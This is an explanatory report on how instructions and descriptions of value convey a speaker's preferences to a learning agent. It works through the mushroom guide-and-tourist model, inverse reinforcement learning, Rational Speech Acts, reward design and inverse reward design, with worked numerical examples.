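# Instructions and Descriptions as Evidence of What a Speaker Values

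## What is the difference between an instruction and a description of value?

A speaker who gives an instruction tells the listener what to do, while a speaker who describes value says what is good or bad and leaves the choice of action to the listener. People do both when they teach or delegate, and both give evidence about what the speaker wants. Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which an agent learns to act to collect reward. The difference matters there because an agent that takes direction in ordinary language has to work out from a few words how to behave, including in situations the speaker never mentioned.

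In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) study the difference using the example of a guide who knows which mushrooms are tasty and which are toxic, and who is helping a tourist who knows neither. If their patch has a spotted red mushroom, a solid blue one and a striped blue one, the guide can say "take the spotted red one". The tourist then knows exactly which mushroom to take here, but not why the guide prefers it. The reason could be its colour, its spots or a wish to keep the tourist away from blue mushrooms. The instruction also gives no direct help at a patch without a spotted red mushroom.

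Or the guide can say "green ones are good". Nothing in this patch is green, so the tourist still has to guess. But the tourist now has a reason to pick a green mushroom at any later patch that has one, even if the guide has never seen that patch.

### The mushroom world

An instruction fixes part of a policy, which is a rule for which action an agent takes in each situation. A description of value gives part of a reward function, which assigns each action or outcome a number representing how much the speaker values it.

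The setting is a contextual bandit, a decision problem in which each choice is a separate, single step among options with visible features. Picking one mushroom has no effect on what grows in the next patch, so the tourist never has to plan ahead, and any bad pick comes from not knowing what is valuable. The features let the learner apply what it learns about one option to others. *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an animal that learns to connect a good taste with ripe yellow colour. If it had connected the taste only with the particular banana it ate, it would know nothing about the next one.

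The guide's values follow a simple formula:

R(a, w) = w · φ(a)

Here a is an option, φ(a) is a list of ones and zeros recording which features the option has, and w is the list of feature weights, the amounts each feature adds to the reward. Every mushroom has one of three colours and one of three textures. Green is worth +2, red 0 and blue −2; spotted is worth +1, solid 0 and striped −1. A spotted red mushroom is therefore worth 0 + 1 = 1. The nine possible mushrooms have the following values.

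| | Spotted (+1) | Solid (0) | Striped (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green (+2) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Red (0) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Blue (−2) | −1 | −2 | −3 |

Each patch shows three different mushrooms out of the nine, which makes 84 possible patches. A tourist who always took the best mushroom on offer would average 1.75 per patch, and one who picked at random would average 0. The additive formula cannot represent a guide who likes spots on red mushrooms but dislikes them on green ones. Much of the work on learning reward functions also assumes that values are additive, because this keeps the number of unknowns small.

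In the simulations of Sumers and colleagues, the guide can choose from 39 utterances. Nine are instructions, one for each mushroom. The other thirty are descriptions, each pairing one of six features with one of five values from −2 to +2. A tourist who gives "take the spotted red one" its fixed meaning picks that mushroom wherever it grows, which is in 28 of the 84 patches, and picks at random in the rest. "Green is worth +2" gives the value of one feature and leaves the other five as uncertain as before, but it helps the tourist choose in the 63 patches that have both a green mushroom and one of another colour. Where two green mushrooms grow together, the tourist cannot tell which of them is better.

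Grammar doesn't reliably distinguish instructions from descriptions. "I'd like the JetBlue flight" is grammatically a statement about the speaker, but to someone holding a list of flights it works as an order to book one of them. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) use this example in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* and point out that it also hints at a general preference for JetBlue. A description can also work as an instruction. At the guide's patch, "blue ones are bad" identifies the spotted red mushroom just as surely as naming it would. Some imperatives also apply beyond the immediate situation. Someone might shout "Cross after that car passes!" or "Look both ways!" to a friend about to step into a busy street, and Sumers and colleagues (2021) observe that the advice to look both ways carries over to other intersections. The mushroom world has no such in-between utterances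 because each of its instructions names a single mushroom, which keeps the comparison clean but makes it less realistic.

### Inferring values from behaviour

The guide could also pick without saying anything. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell introduced in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, is the problem of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. It is relevant to speech because an instruction, as evidence, is much like an observed choice. Both single out one of the available actions, so whatever makes values hard to infer from actions will also make them hard to infer from instructions.

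Suppose the tourist watches the guide take the spotted red mushroom from the patch above. If the guide chooses well, then red plus spotted is worth more than blue plus solid, and more than blue plus striped. The tourist has only these two inequalities from which to infer six unknown weights. A guide who loves red and does not care about spots would make the same choice, and so would a guide who cares only about avoiding blue. The weight of green appears in neither inequality, so the tourist cannot learn from this choice whether green is good or bad.

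Ng and Russell called this degeneracy: a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate three causes:

- A constant reward function is consistent with everything. A guide to whom all mushrooms are equal may pick any of them, including the ones an expert would pick.
- Behaviour does not change when all rewards double, or when each rises by the same amount. Amin and Singh compare this to counting in dollars or in cents.
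- The observer may have seen too little. Two reward functions that disagree about green mushrooms look identical until a green mushroom turns up.

Amin and Singh treat the first two causes as unavoidable and mostly harmless, since they concern how one writes down the reward function. (The mushroom world adds another case, in which raising every colour weight by 1 and lowering every texture weight by 1 leaves the value of all nine mushrooms unchanged.) The third cause is worth removing, and they prove that an observer who can design the expert's environments needs only a small number of them to do so.

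Tourists don't choose the patches, though, and when the set of patches is fixed, some doubt can remain however long they watch. For example, if the weight of solid changes from 0 to +0.9, the nine mushrooms keep the same order, including ties. A perfect guide therefore makes the same picks at all 84 patches, and nobody watching could detect the change.

Whether this matters depends on what the tourist wants the values for. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a learner often does not need a unique answer. If the aim is to compute the best policy, any reward function with the same best policies as the true one will do. A tourist who will only ever choose among these nine mushrooms loses nothing by wrongly believing that solid is worth 0.9. But a tourist deciding whether to walk an extra mile to swap a solid green mushroom for a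 spotted green one would badly underestimate the gain, believing it to be 0.1 when it is 1.

Imperfect experts help a little. If the guide picks better mushrooms more often but not always, the frequency of the lapses reveals how large the gaps in value are, and the weight of solid becomes detectable. But *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that the behaviour of such noisy experts alone determines the reward function only up to a term that depends on the state. In the mushroom world, this term would be a bonus shared by every mushroom in a patch. It raises the value of all three options equally, so the odds of picking each one don't change.

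Language can convey some of what watching someone's choices doesn't show. A description such as "green is worth +2" gives the tourist a weight they couldn't learn by watching any number of picks at patches without green. Roboticists face the same problem when they teach robots by demonstration, and *Masked IRL* (2025) uses remarks like "Stay away from my laptop" to work out which aspects of a demonstration the user cares about. It uses language and demonstrations together, on the view that neither is reliable alone.

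An instruction gives more evidence of what the speaker values than a silent pick does, because the speaker chose to say it, for a listener's benefit, over other things they could have said. Its fixed meaning alone seems to add nothing to the pick.

### Inferring values from a choice of words

The Rational Speech Acts model is a three-step mathematical account of how listeners use the fixed meaning of an utterance to infer what the speaker probably meant. Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013) applied it to the question of why people hear "some" as "not all", even though "some" is still literally true when "all" is.

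1. A literal listener rules out the states of the world in which the utterance is false: L₀(w | u) ∝ [u is true of w] · P(w)
2. A speaker prefers utterances that would lead the literal listener to the truth: S₁(u | w) ∝ exp{β · ln L₀(w | u)}
3. A pragmatic listener asks which state would have led the speaker to choose this utterance: L₁(w | u) ∝ S₁(u | w) · P(w)

Here u is the utterance, w is the state of the world, and P(w) is how likely the listener thought w was before hearing u. The number β sets how reliably the speaker picks the best available utterance, and ∝ means that we scale the results to add up to one.

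In *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, Degen (2023) works through the sentence "Alex ate some of the cookies" for a plate of four. The listener starts by considering every number of eaten cookies from zero to four equally likely, and the speaker can say that Alex ate none, some or all of them. A literal listener who hears "some" rules out zero and gives each of the other four numbers a probability of 0.25. A literal listener who hears "all" is certain that Alex ate four.

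If the speaker knows that Alex ate all four cookies, "all" would lead the literal listener to the truth with probability 1, and "some" with probability 0.25. With β set to 1, the speaker says "all" four times as often as "some", with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. If Alex ate one, two or three cookies, the speaker always says "some" because it is the only true option.

The pragmatic listener reverses this reasoning. On hearing "some", the listener gives one, two and three cookies a weight of 1 each, and four cookies a weight of 0.2. The chance that Alex ate all four is therefore 0.2 out of 3.2, or about 6 percent, compared with 25 percent for the literal listener. The pragmatic listener thus strongly suspects that Alex did not eat them all. How strongly depends on the listener's other beliefs. Degen shows that a listener who knows Alex is a glutton may hear "some" and still think it most likely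 that Alex ate them all. The strength of the suspicion should also depend on what the speaker knows, and Goodman and Stuhlmüller's results in two experiments fit that prediction well.

In the mushroom example, w stands for the guide's feature weights instead of the number of cookies eaten. A tourist who hears "take the spotted red one" can ask which weights would have led the guide to say that and not one of the other 38 things, which makes the instruction evidence about the guide's values. But a tourist with the wrong idea of how the guide chooses words will draw wrong conclusions from them. The guide also has a different aim from the cookie speaker, who wants the listener to have accurate beliefs. Sumers and colleagues' guide wants the tourist to end up with good mushrooms.

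### Where the question came from

For a long time, research on language for artificial agents was mostly about commands. A typical task gave the agent a sentence such as "Go to the red hat" and scored it on whether it got there. Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues (2019) found in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* that more studies made language part of the task than used it only to help an agent learn. Among studies that drew on texts about the task, only a handful used free-form descriptive text. In one, by Branavan and colleagues (2012), a program consulted the manual of the strategy game *Civilization II* while planning its opening moves. In another, from 2018, the creatures in a simple game came with labels such as "an enemy who chases you".

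Text like that describes how a world works, not what is worth having in it. "Scorpions are fast" is equally useful to a player who wants to avoid scorpions and one who wants to catch them. Some researchers had connected language with reward before 2019, but usually to carry out a command. The sentence named a goal, the system built a reward function for reaching it, and the agent trained on that function. The reward function measured success at that command but gave little information about what the speaker cared about in general.

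Interest in those general preferences grew around 2020. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) let human teachers say whatever they liked to a learner and inferred the teachers' preferences from their messages. Lin and colleagues built a related system for flight booking that inferred rewards from the words of a request, whereas earlier systems translated the request into an action and inferred the reward from that action. The new system was more accurate about both users' preferences and the best flight in choices it had not seen before.

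Neither study explained when a speaker would give an order and when a description. The 2021 paper by Sumers and colleagues began to answer this by modeling a speaker who picks words for their effect on the listener's later choices. Its speakers could only send messages about what features are worth, such as "blue, −2". The following year, *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) added instructions and put both kinds of utterance under one objective. *How to talk so AI will learn* then tested the idea on people. Under that objective, the guide judges "take the spotted red one" and "green ones are good" by how much reward the tourist can expect after hearing each, at this patch and at any others the tourist will visit alone.

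## How well does each kind of utterance carry over to new situations?

To work out how much reward an utterance will bring, the guide has to predict what the tourist will do after hearing it and weigh the patch in view against later ones. Sumers and colleagues take this framework from reward design, an older problem that did not involve language.

### Reward design

Anyone who builds a reinforcement-learning agent has to give it a reward function. The agent may behave better if that function differs from an exact statement of what the builder wants. Reward design is the problem of finding the reward function that leads to the best behaviour.

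Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, set the problem up in terms of evolution, which shapes what animals find rewarding but leaves each animal to learn the details of its own surroundings. Their definition has a learning agent, a set of reward functions it could have, a range of environments it might live in, and a fitness function that scores its whole life. The optimal reward function is

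r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

where h is the history of an agent that learns with reward function r in a randomly drawn environment, and F(h) is the fitness of that history.

In one simulation by Singh and colleagues, a creature lives on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by one for every step on which it isn't hungry. Water adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty creature cannot eat. Of the 3,240 reward functions they tried, many did better than any based only on hunger, and all of those penalised thirst. The best one gave a hungry creature −0.05 if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it wasn't, a penalty of 0.04 for thirst. When the penalty was too large, the creature kept its thirst down but ate too little.

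In a second simulation, food came in boxes, and in one version no food appeared until halfway through the creature's life. The best reward function for that version made opening boxes rewarding in itself. Opening boxes didn't improve fitness in the first half, but the creature was ready to eat as soon as food appeared.

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis express the same idea through a designer who chooses an agent's internal goals to serve the designer's own. The thirst penalty is useful because the creature is a limited learner. A perfect planner wouldn't need the penalty, because it would work out that it must drink in order to eat.

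Sometimes a reward function carries over poorly to a new situation because its designer didn't foresee that situation. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) defines a reward design problem by the true reward function, a model of the world, a set of proxy reward functions the designer can choose from, and a model of how the agent will behave given each proxy. The designer wants the proxy that leads the agent to earn the most true reward in that world. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot to reach a target, expects it to meet grass and dirt, and writes a reward function that works well on both. The robot then comes to lava. Alice never thought about lava, so her reward function assigns it an arbitrary value, and the robot may drive into it.

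Sumers and colleagues treat an utterance as a proxy of this kind. The guide is the designer and the tourist is the agent, but the guide picks one of 39 things to say instead of writing a reward function. Sumers and colleagues say this extends reward design from a single known problem to a mixture of known and unknown ones. This fairly describes the step from Alice's robot, although Singh and colleagues had already averaged over many environments. The guide is in between, able to see one patch but knowing only in general terms what the others might hold.

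### What the tourist does after hearing each utterance

The guide plans for a literal listener, who follows an instruction if the named mushroom is there and otherwise picks at random.

A description takes a little more work. Before the guide speaks, the tourist thinks each feature is equally likely to be worth −2, −1, 0, +1 or +2, so the expected value of every feature is 0. After hearing "green is worth +2", the tourist changes that one value, adds up the expected value of each mushroom's features and chooses by a softmax rule:

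π(a | u) ∝ exp{3 · expected reward of a after hearing u}

The 3 sets how strongly the tourist favours the mushroom that looks best. At a patch with one green mushroom and two others, the green one has an expected reward of 2 and a weight of e⁶, or about 403. The others have a weight of 1 each, so the tourist takes the green one 99.5 percent of the time. "Spotted is worth +1" has a weaker effect. A lone spotted mushroom gets a weight of e³, about 20, and the tourist takes it 91 percent of the time. (This gives the guide a motive to exaggerate.)

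If no mushroom in the patch is green, each one has an expected reward of 0 and the tourist picks at random, just as they would after an instruction to take a mushroom that isn't there. Instructions and descriptions therefore fail in the same way when they don't apply. How well each carries over depends on how often it applies and how good the resulting picks are.

### The guide's objective

The guide scores each utterance u by

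U(u) = (1/H) · Present(u) + (1 − 1/H) · Future(u)

Present(u) is the expected reward from the patch s that the guide can see:

Present(u) = Σ π(a | u, s) · R(a, w)

The sum multiplies each mushroom's true value by the chance that the tourist takes it, and adds up the results for all the mushrooms in the patch. The tourist chooses based on beliefs that may be incomplete or wrong, but the guide scores the result by the mushrooms' true values.

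Future(u) is the same quantity averaged over all 84 possible patches. The guide doesn't know which ones the tourist will visit, and treats them all as equally likely at each later stop.

H, the horizon, is the number of mushrooms the tourist will pick after hearing the utterance. The first comes from the patch in view and the other H − 1 come from unknown patches. U is the average reward per pick. At H = 1, the guide is present for the only pick that counts. At H = 4, the visible patch contributes a quarter of the weight in U, and at very long horizons it hardly counts. Sumers and colleagues use H as a measure of autonomy. The horizon is short for an agent that gets new directions before every action and long for one that works alone.

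One would expect a guide with a longer horizon to say more widely useful things. *How to talk so your robot will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of *How to talk so AI will learn*, states as a theorem that future reward never falls as the horizon H grows. The theorem holds for a guide who always picks the best utterance, because such a guide accepts less present reward only to get more future reward. If the guide sometimes picks a worse utterance, the division by H can make future reward fall as H grows.

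Suppose the patch holds a spotted green mushroom and two blue ones, solid and striped, and the guide can say either "green is worth +2" or the useless "red is worth 0". The first remark is better by 3.64 at H = 1, but by only 1.28 at very long horizons, because later patches don't always contain a green mushroom. The guide makes fewer mistakes when the gap is large, so lengthening the horizon makes the useless remark slightly more likely. *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* leaves out the division and uses U = Present + (H − 1) · Future. The best utterance is the same, but the gap now widens as H grows, and the theorem holds for fallible guides too.

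### A worked example

The guide and the tourist come to a new patch. It has a spotted red mushroom worth 1, a striped red one worth −1 and a solid blue one worth −2.

If the guide says "take the spotted red one", the tourist takes it and earns 1. A third of later patches have a spotted red mushroom too, and the tourist earns 1 there. In the other two thirds the tourist picks at random from mushrooms that are not spotted red. The nine kinds have values that add up to 0, so the remaining eight add up to −1 and average −1/8. The future reward is

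(1/3) · 1 + (2/3) · (−1/8) = 1/4

The same steps work for any instruction. If the named mushroom is worth v, the other eight average −v/8, and the future reward is v/3 − v/12 = v/4. Even "take the spotted green one", which names the best mushroom, has a future reward of only 0.75, compared with 1.75 for perfect picks.

If the guide says "green is worth +2" instead, the tourist sees nothing green, picks at random and can expect (1 − 1 − 2)/3 = −0.67. The tourist does better on later patches. Of the 84 possible patches, 64 have at least one green mushroom, and green mushrooms are worth 2 on average. The other 20 have only red and blue mushrooms, which average −1. A tourist who always took a green mushroom when possible would average (64 · 2 − 20)/84 = 1.29, but the softmax rule occasionally picks another color, which lowers the average to 1.28.

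If the guide can choose only between these two utterances, it should give the instruction at H = 2, where the instruction scores 0.63 and the description 0.31. At H = 3 it should give the description, which scores 0.63 compared with 0.50 for the instruction. The two scores are equal at about H = 2.6.

But the guide has 37 other options, and one of them, "Spotted is worth +2", beats both at H = 2 and at H = 3. It leads the tourist to the spotted red mushroom almost as surely as naming that mushroom would, and it still has some use at later patches.

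| Utterance | Present | Future | U at H = 1 | H = 2 | H = 3 | H = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| "Spotted is worth +2" | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| "Green is worth +2" | −0.67 | 1.28 | −0.67 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.79 |

The statement in the middle row is an exaggeration, because spots are actually worth +1. But even the true statement, "spotted is worth +1", beats the instruction at H = 2, with a score of 0.67. So in this patch, the instruction is the best thing to say only when the tourist has a single mushroom to pick.

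### Some descriptions carry over worse than some instructions

The future reward of an utterance doesn't depend on the patch where the guide says it, so we can compare utterances directly.

| Utterance | Future reward |
|---|---|
| "Green is worth +2" | 1.28 |
| "Blue is worth −2" | 0.96 |
| "Take the spotted green one" | 0.75 |
| "Spotted is worth +1" | 0.56 |
| "Take the solid green one" | 0.50 |
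| "Striped is worth −1" | 0.43 |
| "Take the spotted red one" | 0.25 |
| "Red is worth 0" | 0.00 |

The best description gets the tourist 73 percent of the way from random picking to perfect knowledge, and the best instruction gets 43 percent. But some instructions carry over better than some descriptions. "Take the spotted green one" is more useful at later patches than any true statement about texture, because the colours differ in value twice as much as the textures do. A description carries over well if it concerns a feature that matters a lot, and a guide who describes a minor feature could do better by naming a good mushroom.

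"Green is worth +2" is better than "blue is worth −2", even though the two weights are the same size. A tourist who knows only that blue is bad can avoid it in 83 of the 84 patches, but must then guess between red and green mushrooms, which average 1. A tourist who knows only that green is good has to guess in the 20 patches without green mushrooms, but averages 2 in the rest.

### Simulations over all 84 patches

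Sumers and colleagues simulated a guide at every patch, for horizons from 1 to 10. With a reliability setting of β = 10, the guide picked nearly the best utterance each time. It could use only instructions in some runs, only descriptions in others, and both in the rest.

At H = 1 the guide with only instructions reached the ceiling of 1.75, since it could always name the best mushroom in view. The guide with only descriptions did nearly as well. In 75 of the 84 three-mushroom patches, some description points to the best mushroom and neither of the others, and a guide who used descriptions without mistakes would average about 1.67. No description does this in a patch with spotted green, solid green and spotted red mushrooms, where the best one shares its colour with one of the others and its texture with the other, so the guide can only narrow the choice to two. The advantage of instructions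 grows when there are more options.

A guide who can only give instructions falls behind as the horizon lengthens. If the guide always names the best mushroom in view, the instructions have an average future reward of 1.75/4, or 0.44. Averaged over all starting patches, this guide scores 1.09 at H = 2 and 0.57 at H = 10. Saying "green is worth +2" every time scores 1.28 at every horizon, because averaging over the starting patches is the same as averaging over the later ones. By this measure, the description is already ahead at H = 2. It does unusually badly in the worked example because that patch has no green mushroom.

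A guide who can only give instructions can do a little better by naming a mushroom that isn't in the current patch. In the worked example, "take the spotted green one" leaves the tourist to pick at random now but has a future reward of 0.75, and it beats naming the spotted red one from H = 5 onward. The simulated guide with only instructions still favoured the patch in view at H = 10, with a present reward well above its future reward. The guide with only descriptions had nearly equal present and future rewards at that horizon.

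When the guide had both kinds of utterance, it used only descriptions above H = 2. At H = 1 the best utterance is an instruction in all 84 patches, though sometimes by a very small margin. At H = 2 an instruction is best in only eight. Seven of these are the patches with both a spotted green and a striped green mushroom, where "green is worth +2" leaves the tourist to choose between one worth 3 and one worth 1. From H = 3 on, an instruction is never best, though in those seven patches the description is better by less than 0.02 at H = 3.

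The kind of description also changes as the horizon lengthens. In the example that Sumers and colleagues show, the guide first steers the tourist to the spotted red mushroom, then describes blue as very bad, and finally describes green as good, even though the patch has nothing green in it. The same happens with the patch from the start of the report, which has spotted red, solid blue and striped blue mushrooms. The best thing to say there is "take the spotted red one" at H = 1, "blue is worth −2" from H = 2 to H = 8, and "green is worth +2" from H = 9. The remark about blue remains the best for so long because it picks out the spotted red mushroom almost perfectly here and is the second most useful thing to know elsewhere. In the worked example, describing green becomes best at H = 4, because spots, the feature that picks out the best mushroom there, are much less useful to describe at later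 patches.

Descriptions chosen only for the present patch carry over badly. In *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, Sumers and colleagues simulated speakers who could send only descriptions, in a world with the same nine values. When a speaker considered only the options in view, its listener earned 1.28 on those options but averaged 0.52 over all 84 sets of options, slightly below the 0.54 average for a speaker who picked true descriptions at random. Messages carried over better when the speaker considered the whole range of choices the listener might face. So descriptions have an advantage at later patches partly because the speaker has those patches in mind.

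### How much depends on the assumptions?

These results are calculated from the model's assumptions about the tourist, the patches and the values. Some of these assumptions matter more than others.

The tourist starts out expecting every feature to be worth 0, so hearing "red is worth 0" doesn't help. It could be the most useful thing the guide could say to a tourist who believed that red mushrooms were delicious. A tourist who already knew that green was good would gain nothing from being told so.

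The guide also assumes that all 84 patches are equally likely later on. If the tourist often returns to the same patch, instructions look much better. In the worked example, if more than 38 percent of later patches are exact repeats of the first and the rest are random, "take the spotted red one" beats "green is worth +2" at every horizon. Plenty of real work is repetitive in this way, and telling someone what to do may be enough for it.

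Descriptions benefit from the assumption that a mushroom's value is the sum of its features' values. If striped green mushrooms were poisonous and worth −10 instead of 1, while the other eight kept their values, a tourist who had heard that green is worth +2 would average about −1.5, worse than the −1.2 from picking at random. A tourist told to take the spotted green one would average −0.2. Wherever the named mushroom grows, an instruction is safe from this kind of exception because it covers only that mushroom.

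The most important assumption is that a tourist who can't find the named mushroom picks at random. The result that an instruction is worth only v/4 in the future depends on this assumption, and so does much of the case for descriptions at long horizons. Sumers and colleagues told their participants that tourists would behave this way, so the participants' choices aren't evidence of whether the assumption is realistic. The approach also works without it. In separate simulations, where the tourist could learn from the mushrooms it picked as well as from the guide, Sumers and colleagues had the tourist use what it had learned so far instead of picking at random.

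Real tourists would probably do something more sensible even on the first day. If they were told to take the spotted green one and found none, they might take another green mushroom or another spotted one. Suppose the tourist always picks the mushroom that shares the most features with the one the guide named, and breaks ties at random. An instruction naming a mushroom worth v then has a future reward of 0.46v instead of 0.25v. In the worked example, the instruction now scores higher than "green is worth +2" at H = 3 as well, by 0.64 to 0.63, but lower from H = 4 onward. The future reward of "Take the spotted green one" rises from 0.75 to 1.39, which is higher than that of any description in the model.

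This change alone in the tourist's behaviour makes the best instruction outperform the best description at later patches, because the tourist treats the colour and texture of the named mushroom as clues to what the guide values. A literal listener, by definition, ignores such clues.

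## What should a listener infer about a speaker's values from an instruction?

A tourist who treats the colour and texture of the named mushroom as clues is already guessing at the guide's values. A pragmatic listener makes that guess systematically, by asking how likely the guide would have been to give this instruction under each possible set of feature weights:

P(w | u, s, H) ∝ P(u | w, s, H) · P(w)

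This is the last step of the Rational Speech Acts model, with the guide's score U in place of the cookie speaker's aim. The chance that a guide with weights w and horizon H would say u at patch s is proportional to exp{β · U(u)}. The tourist needs to know H to use this formula, and for now we assume it does.

### One instruction at one patch

Return to the patch with a spotted red mushroom, a striped red one and a solid blue one. To keep the arithmetic small, let the guide say only "take the spotted red one", "take the striped red one" or "take the solid blue one", and let the tourist pick once, so that H = 1. The score of each instruction is then the value of the mushroom it names. With β = 3 and the true weights, the guide names the spotted red one with probability

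e³ / (e³ + e⁻³ + e⁻⁶) = 20.09 / 20.14 = 0.997

If the two texture weights are swapped, so that spotted is worth −1 and striped +1, the spotted red mushroom is worth −1 and the striped red one +1. The probability of hearing "take the spotted red one" then falls to e⁻³ / 20.14, or 0.0025. The instruction is e⁶ times as likely under the true weights as under the swapped ones, so a tourist who began by thinking the two sets equally likely should now favour the true one by about 400 to 1.

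Other rivals to the true weights do much better:

| What the guide might value | Chance of "take the spotted red one" |
|---|---|
| The true weights | 0.997 |
| The true weights, but with green worth −2 | 0.997 |
| Only spots (spotted +1, everything else 0) | 0.909 |
| Only avoiding blue (blue −2, everything else 0) | 0.499 |
| Nothing (every feature 0) | 0.333 |
| The true weights with spotted and striped swapped | 0.0025 |

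The instruction is strong evidence that the guide prefers spots to stripes. It is weak evidence about blue, since a guide who cared only about spots would very probably have said the same thing. Like a silent pick at a patch without green mushrooms, it is no evidence about green. An instruction reveals a local preference in the sense that it shows how the guide ranks the available options but doesn't change the tourist's beliefs about anything else.

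When H = 1, letting the guide say more things would not help the tourist learn the value of green. The guide scores every utterance by what the tourist will pick at this patch, so the true value of green cannot affect what the guide says. With only three instructions and one pick, the tourist learns exactly as much as it would from watching a guide who picks in silence and makes mistakes at the same rate.

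The tourist can still get a lot out of the instruction. If it starts out with the same beliefs as the literal listener, there are 15,625 equally likely sets of weights, and averaging over them in proportion to their new probabilities gives these estimates:

| Feature | True weight | Estimate after the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Spotted | +1 | 1.08 |
| Solid | 0 | −0.45 |
| Striped | −1 | −0.63 |
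| Green | +2 | 0 |
| Red | 0 | 0.45 |
| Blue | −2 | −0.45 |

Spots get most of the credit because they distinguish the chosen mushroom from both others, while redness distinguishes it only from the blue one. Solid and blue get equal blame because the tourist saw them only together.

A pragmatic tourist, who acts on these estimates using the same softmax rule as before, averages 0.86 at later patches. With the same words, the literal listener averages 0.25, and the tourist who looks for the closest match to the named mushroom averages 0.46. Even a literal listener who hears the true description "spotted is worth +1" averages only 0.56. But the pragmatic tourist somewhat overestimates the value of red, so when a spotted red mushroom and a spotted green one grow together, they usually take the red one, which is worth 2 less.

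### What the horizon changes

If the guide is also thinking about later patches, the same instruction means something slightly different. Suppose first that the guide can still name only the three visible mushrooms. Naming a mushroom worth v adds v to the present reward but only v/4 to the future reward, apart from an amount that is the same for every instruction. Naming the wrong mushroom therefore loses less reward per pick, so the guide is more likely to do it by mistake. At H = 4, the odds against the swapped textures fall from about 400 to 1 to about 14 to 1.

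A long horizon makes the instruction informative about green after all if the guide could also have named any of the six absent mushrooms. If green were valuable, a guide thinking mainly of later patches would have had good reason to say "take the spotted green one". A tourist who hears "take the spotted red one" instead, and who assumes a very long horizon and a guide limited to the nine instructions, should think green is about four times as likely to be worth −2 as +2.

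That conclusion is sound only if the guide had later patches in mind, not just the mushrooms in front of them. In simulations, Sumers and colleagues found that a pragmatic listener who assumes too long a horizon generalises too far and can do worse than a literal listener. A tourist who doesn't know the horizon H has to infer it along with the weights.

### Inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already applied this kind of reasoning to reward functions that engineers write down. Alice's robot was in danger from lava because it took her reward function as a complete statement of what she wanted. Their proposal, inverse reward design, is to treat the reward function she wrote as evidence about the one she had in mind, given the setting she wrote it for. They assume that she is more likely to write a given reward function the better the robot would behave with it, by her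 true standards, in that setting:

P(w̃ | w, M) ∝ exp{β · expected true reward, under w, of a robot that follows w̃ in M}

The weights she wrote are w̃, the weights she has in mind are w, and M is the training environment. Multiplying by P(w) and rescaling gives the robot's beliefs about w, just as it does for the tourist.

The training map had no lava, so Alice would have been equally likely to write the same reward function whatever she thinks of lava. Lava is in the same position as green at our patch. The robot learns from the function how Alice trades off grass against a longer path, but it recognizes that her omission of lava isn't evidence of what she thinks of it, so its beliefs about lava don't change.

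Computing these beliefs exactly is hard, because the robot would have to work out how it would have behaved under every reward function Alice might have written. In one of the paper's two approximations, the robot instead works out only how it would behave on the training map with the reward function she did write, then pretends that she demonstrated that behaviour β times. This approximation treats the stated reward only as a claim about which behaviour is good on that map.

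Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in simulated grid worlds. The training map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and 5 percent of the test map was lava. A robot that followed the stated reward literally often drove through the lava. A more cautious robot, which inferred a range of possible rewards and chose the path with the best worst-case result, largely avoided it. In another version, the robot had two sensors that agreed during training but disagreed about lava, which one classified as the target and the other as grass. The literal robot could treat lava as the target, depending on which sensor its reward function used, while the cautious robot went to the target that both sensors identified.

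They also tried a harder, more realistic version in which the robot had no "lava" feature, only 50 raw measurements of each square. Inference still helped when the designer's reward was computed directly from the measurements. It helped less when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier labelled some lava squares as target.

A robot that plans for the worst case can miss good outcomes because it avoids everything it is unsure about. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it would avoid even a giant pot of gold. A tourist who planned this way after hearing our instruction would avoid green mushrooms, even though they are the best ones.

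The tourist can interpret what the guide says in the same way. "Take the spotted red one" acts like a reward function that gives reward only for spotted red mushrooms, and "spotted is worth +1" states one weight directly. Sumers and colleagues regard the tourist's inference as equivalent to inverse reward design when the horizon is known. They see two advantages in speech. People who couldn't write a reward function can still talk, and they can talk about things that aren't there, such as a poisonous mushroom the tourist hasn't yet seen. A disadvantage is that the tourist can't look up which patches the guide had in mind, whereas Alice's robot can look up which map it trained on.

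### Commands, demonstrations and corrections as choices

The inference above needs only two ingredients, a list of things the guide could have said and a prediction of what the tourist would do after each. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, argue that the same two ingredients are enough to interpret many other kinds of human behaviour. They call the first the choice set, C, and the second the grounding, ψ, which translates each choice into behaviour by the robot. The person is then more likely to make choices that translate into rewarding behaviour:

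P(c | r, C) ∝ exp{β · expected reward of ψ(c)}

The table shows how this works for a robot moving around a room.

| What the person does | What they could have done | How the robot translates it |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates a path | Any path | That path |
| Pushes the robot | Any push | The robot's own path, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
| Switches the robot off | Switch it off or leave it on | Staying put from now on |
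| Gives a command | Any relevant command | A random path that fits the command |
| Writes a reward function | Any reward function in a given set | What the robot would do with it in training |

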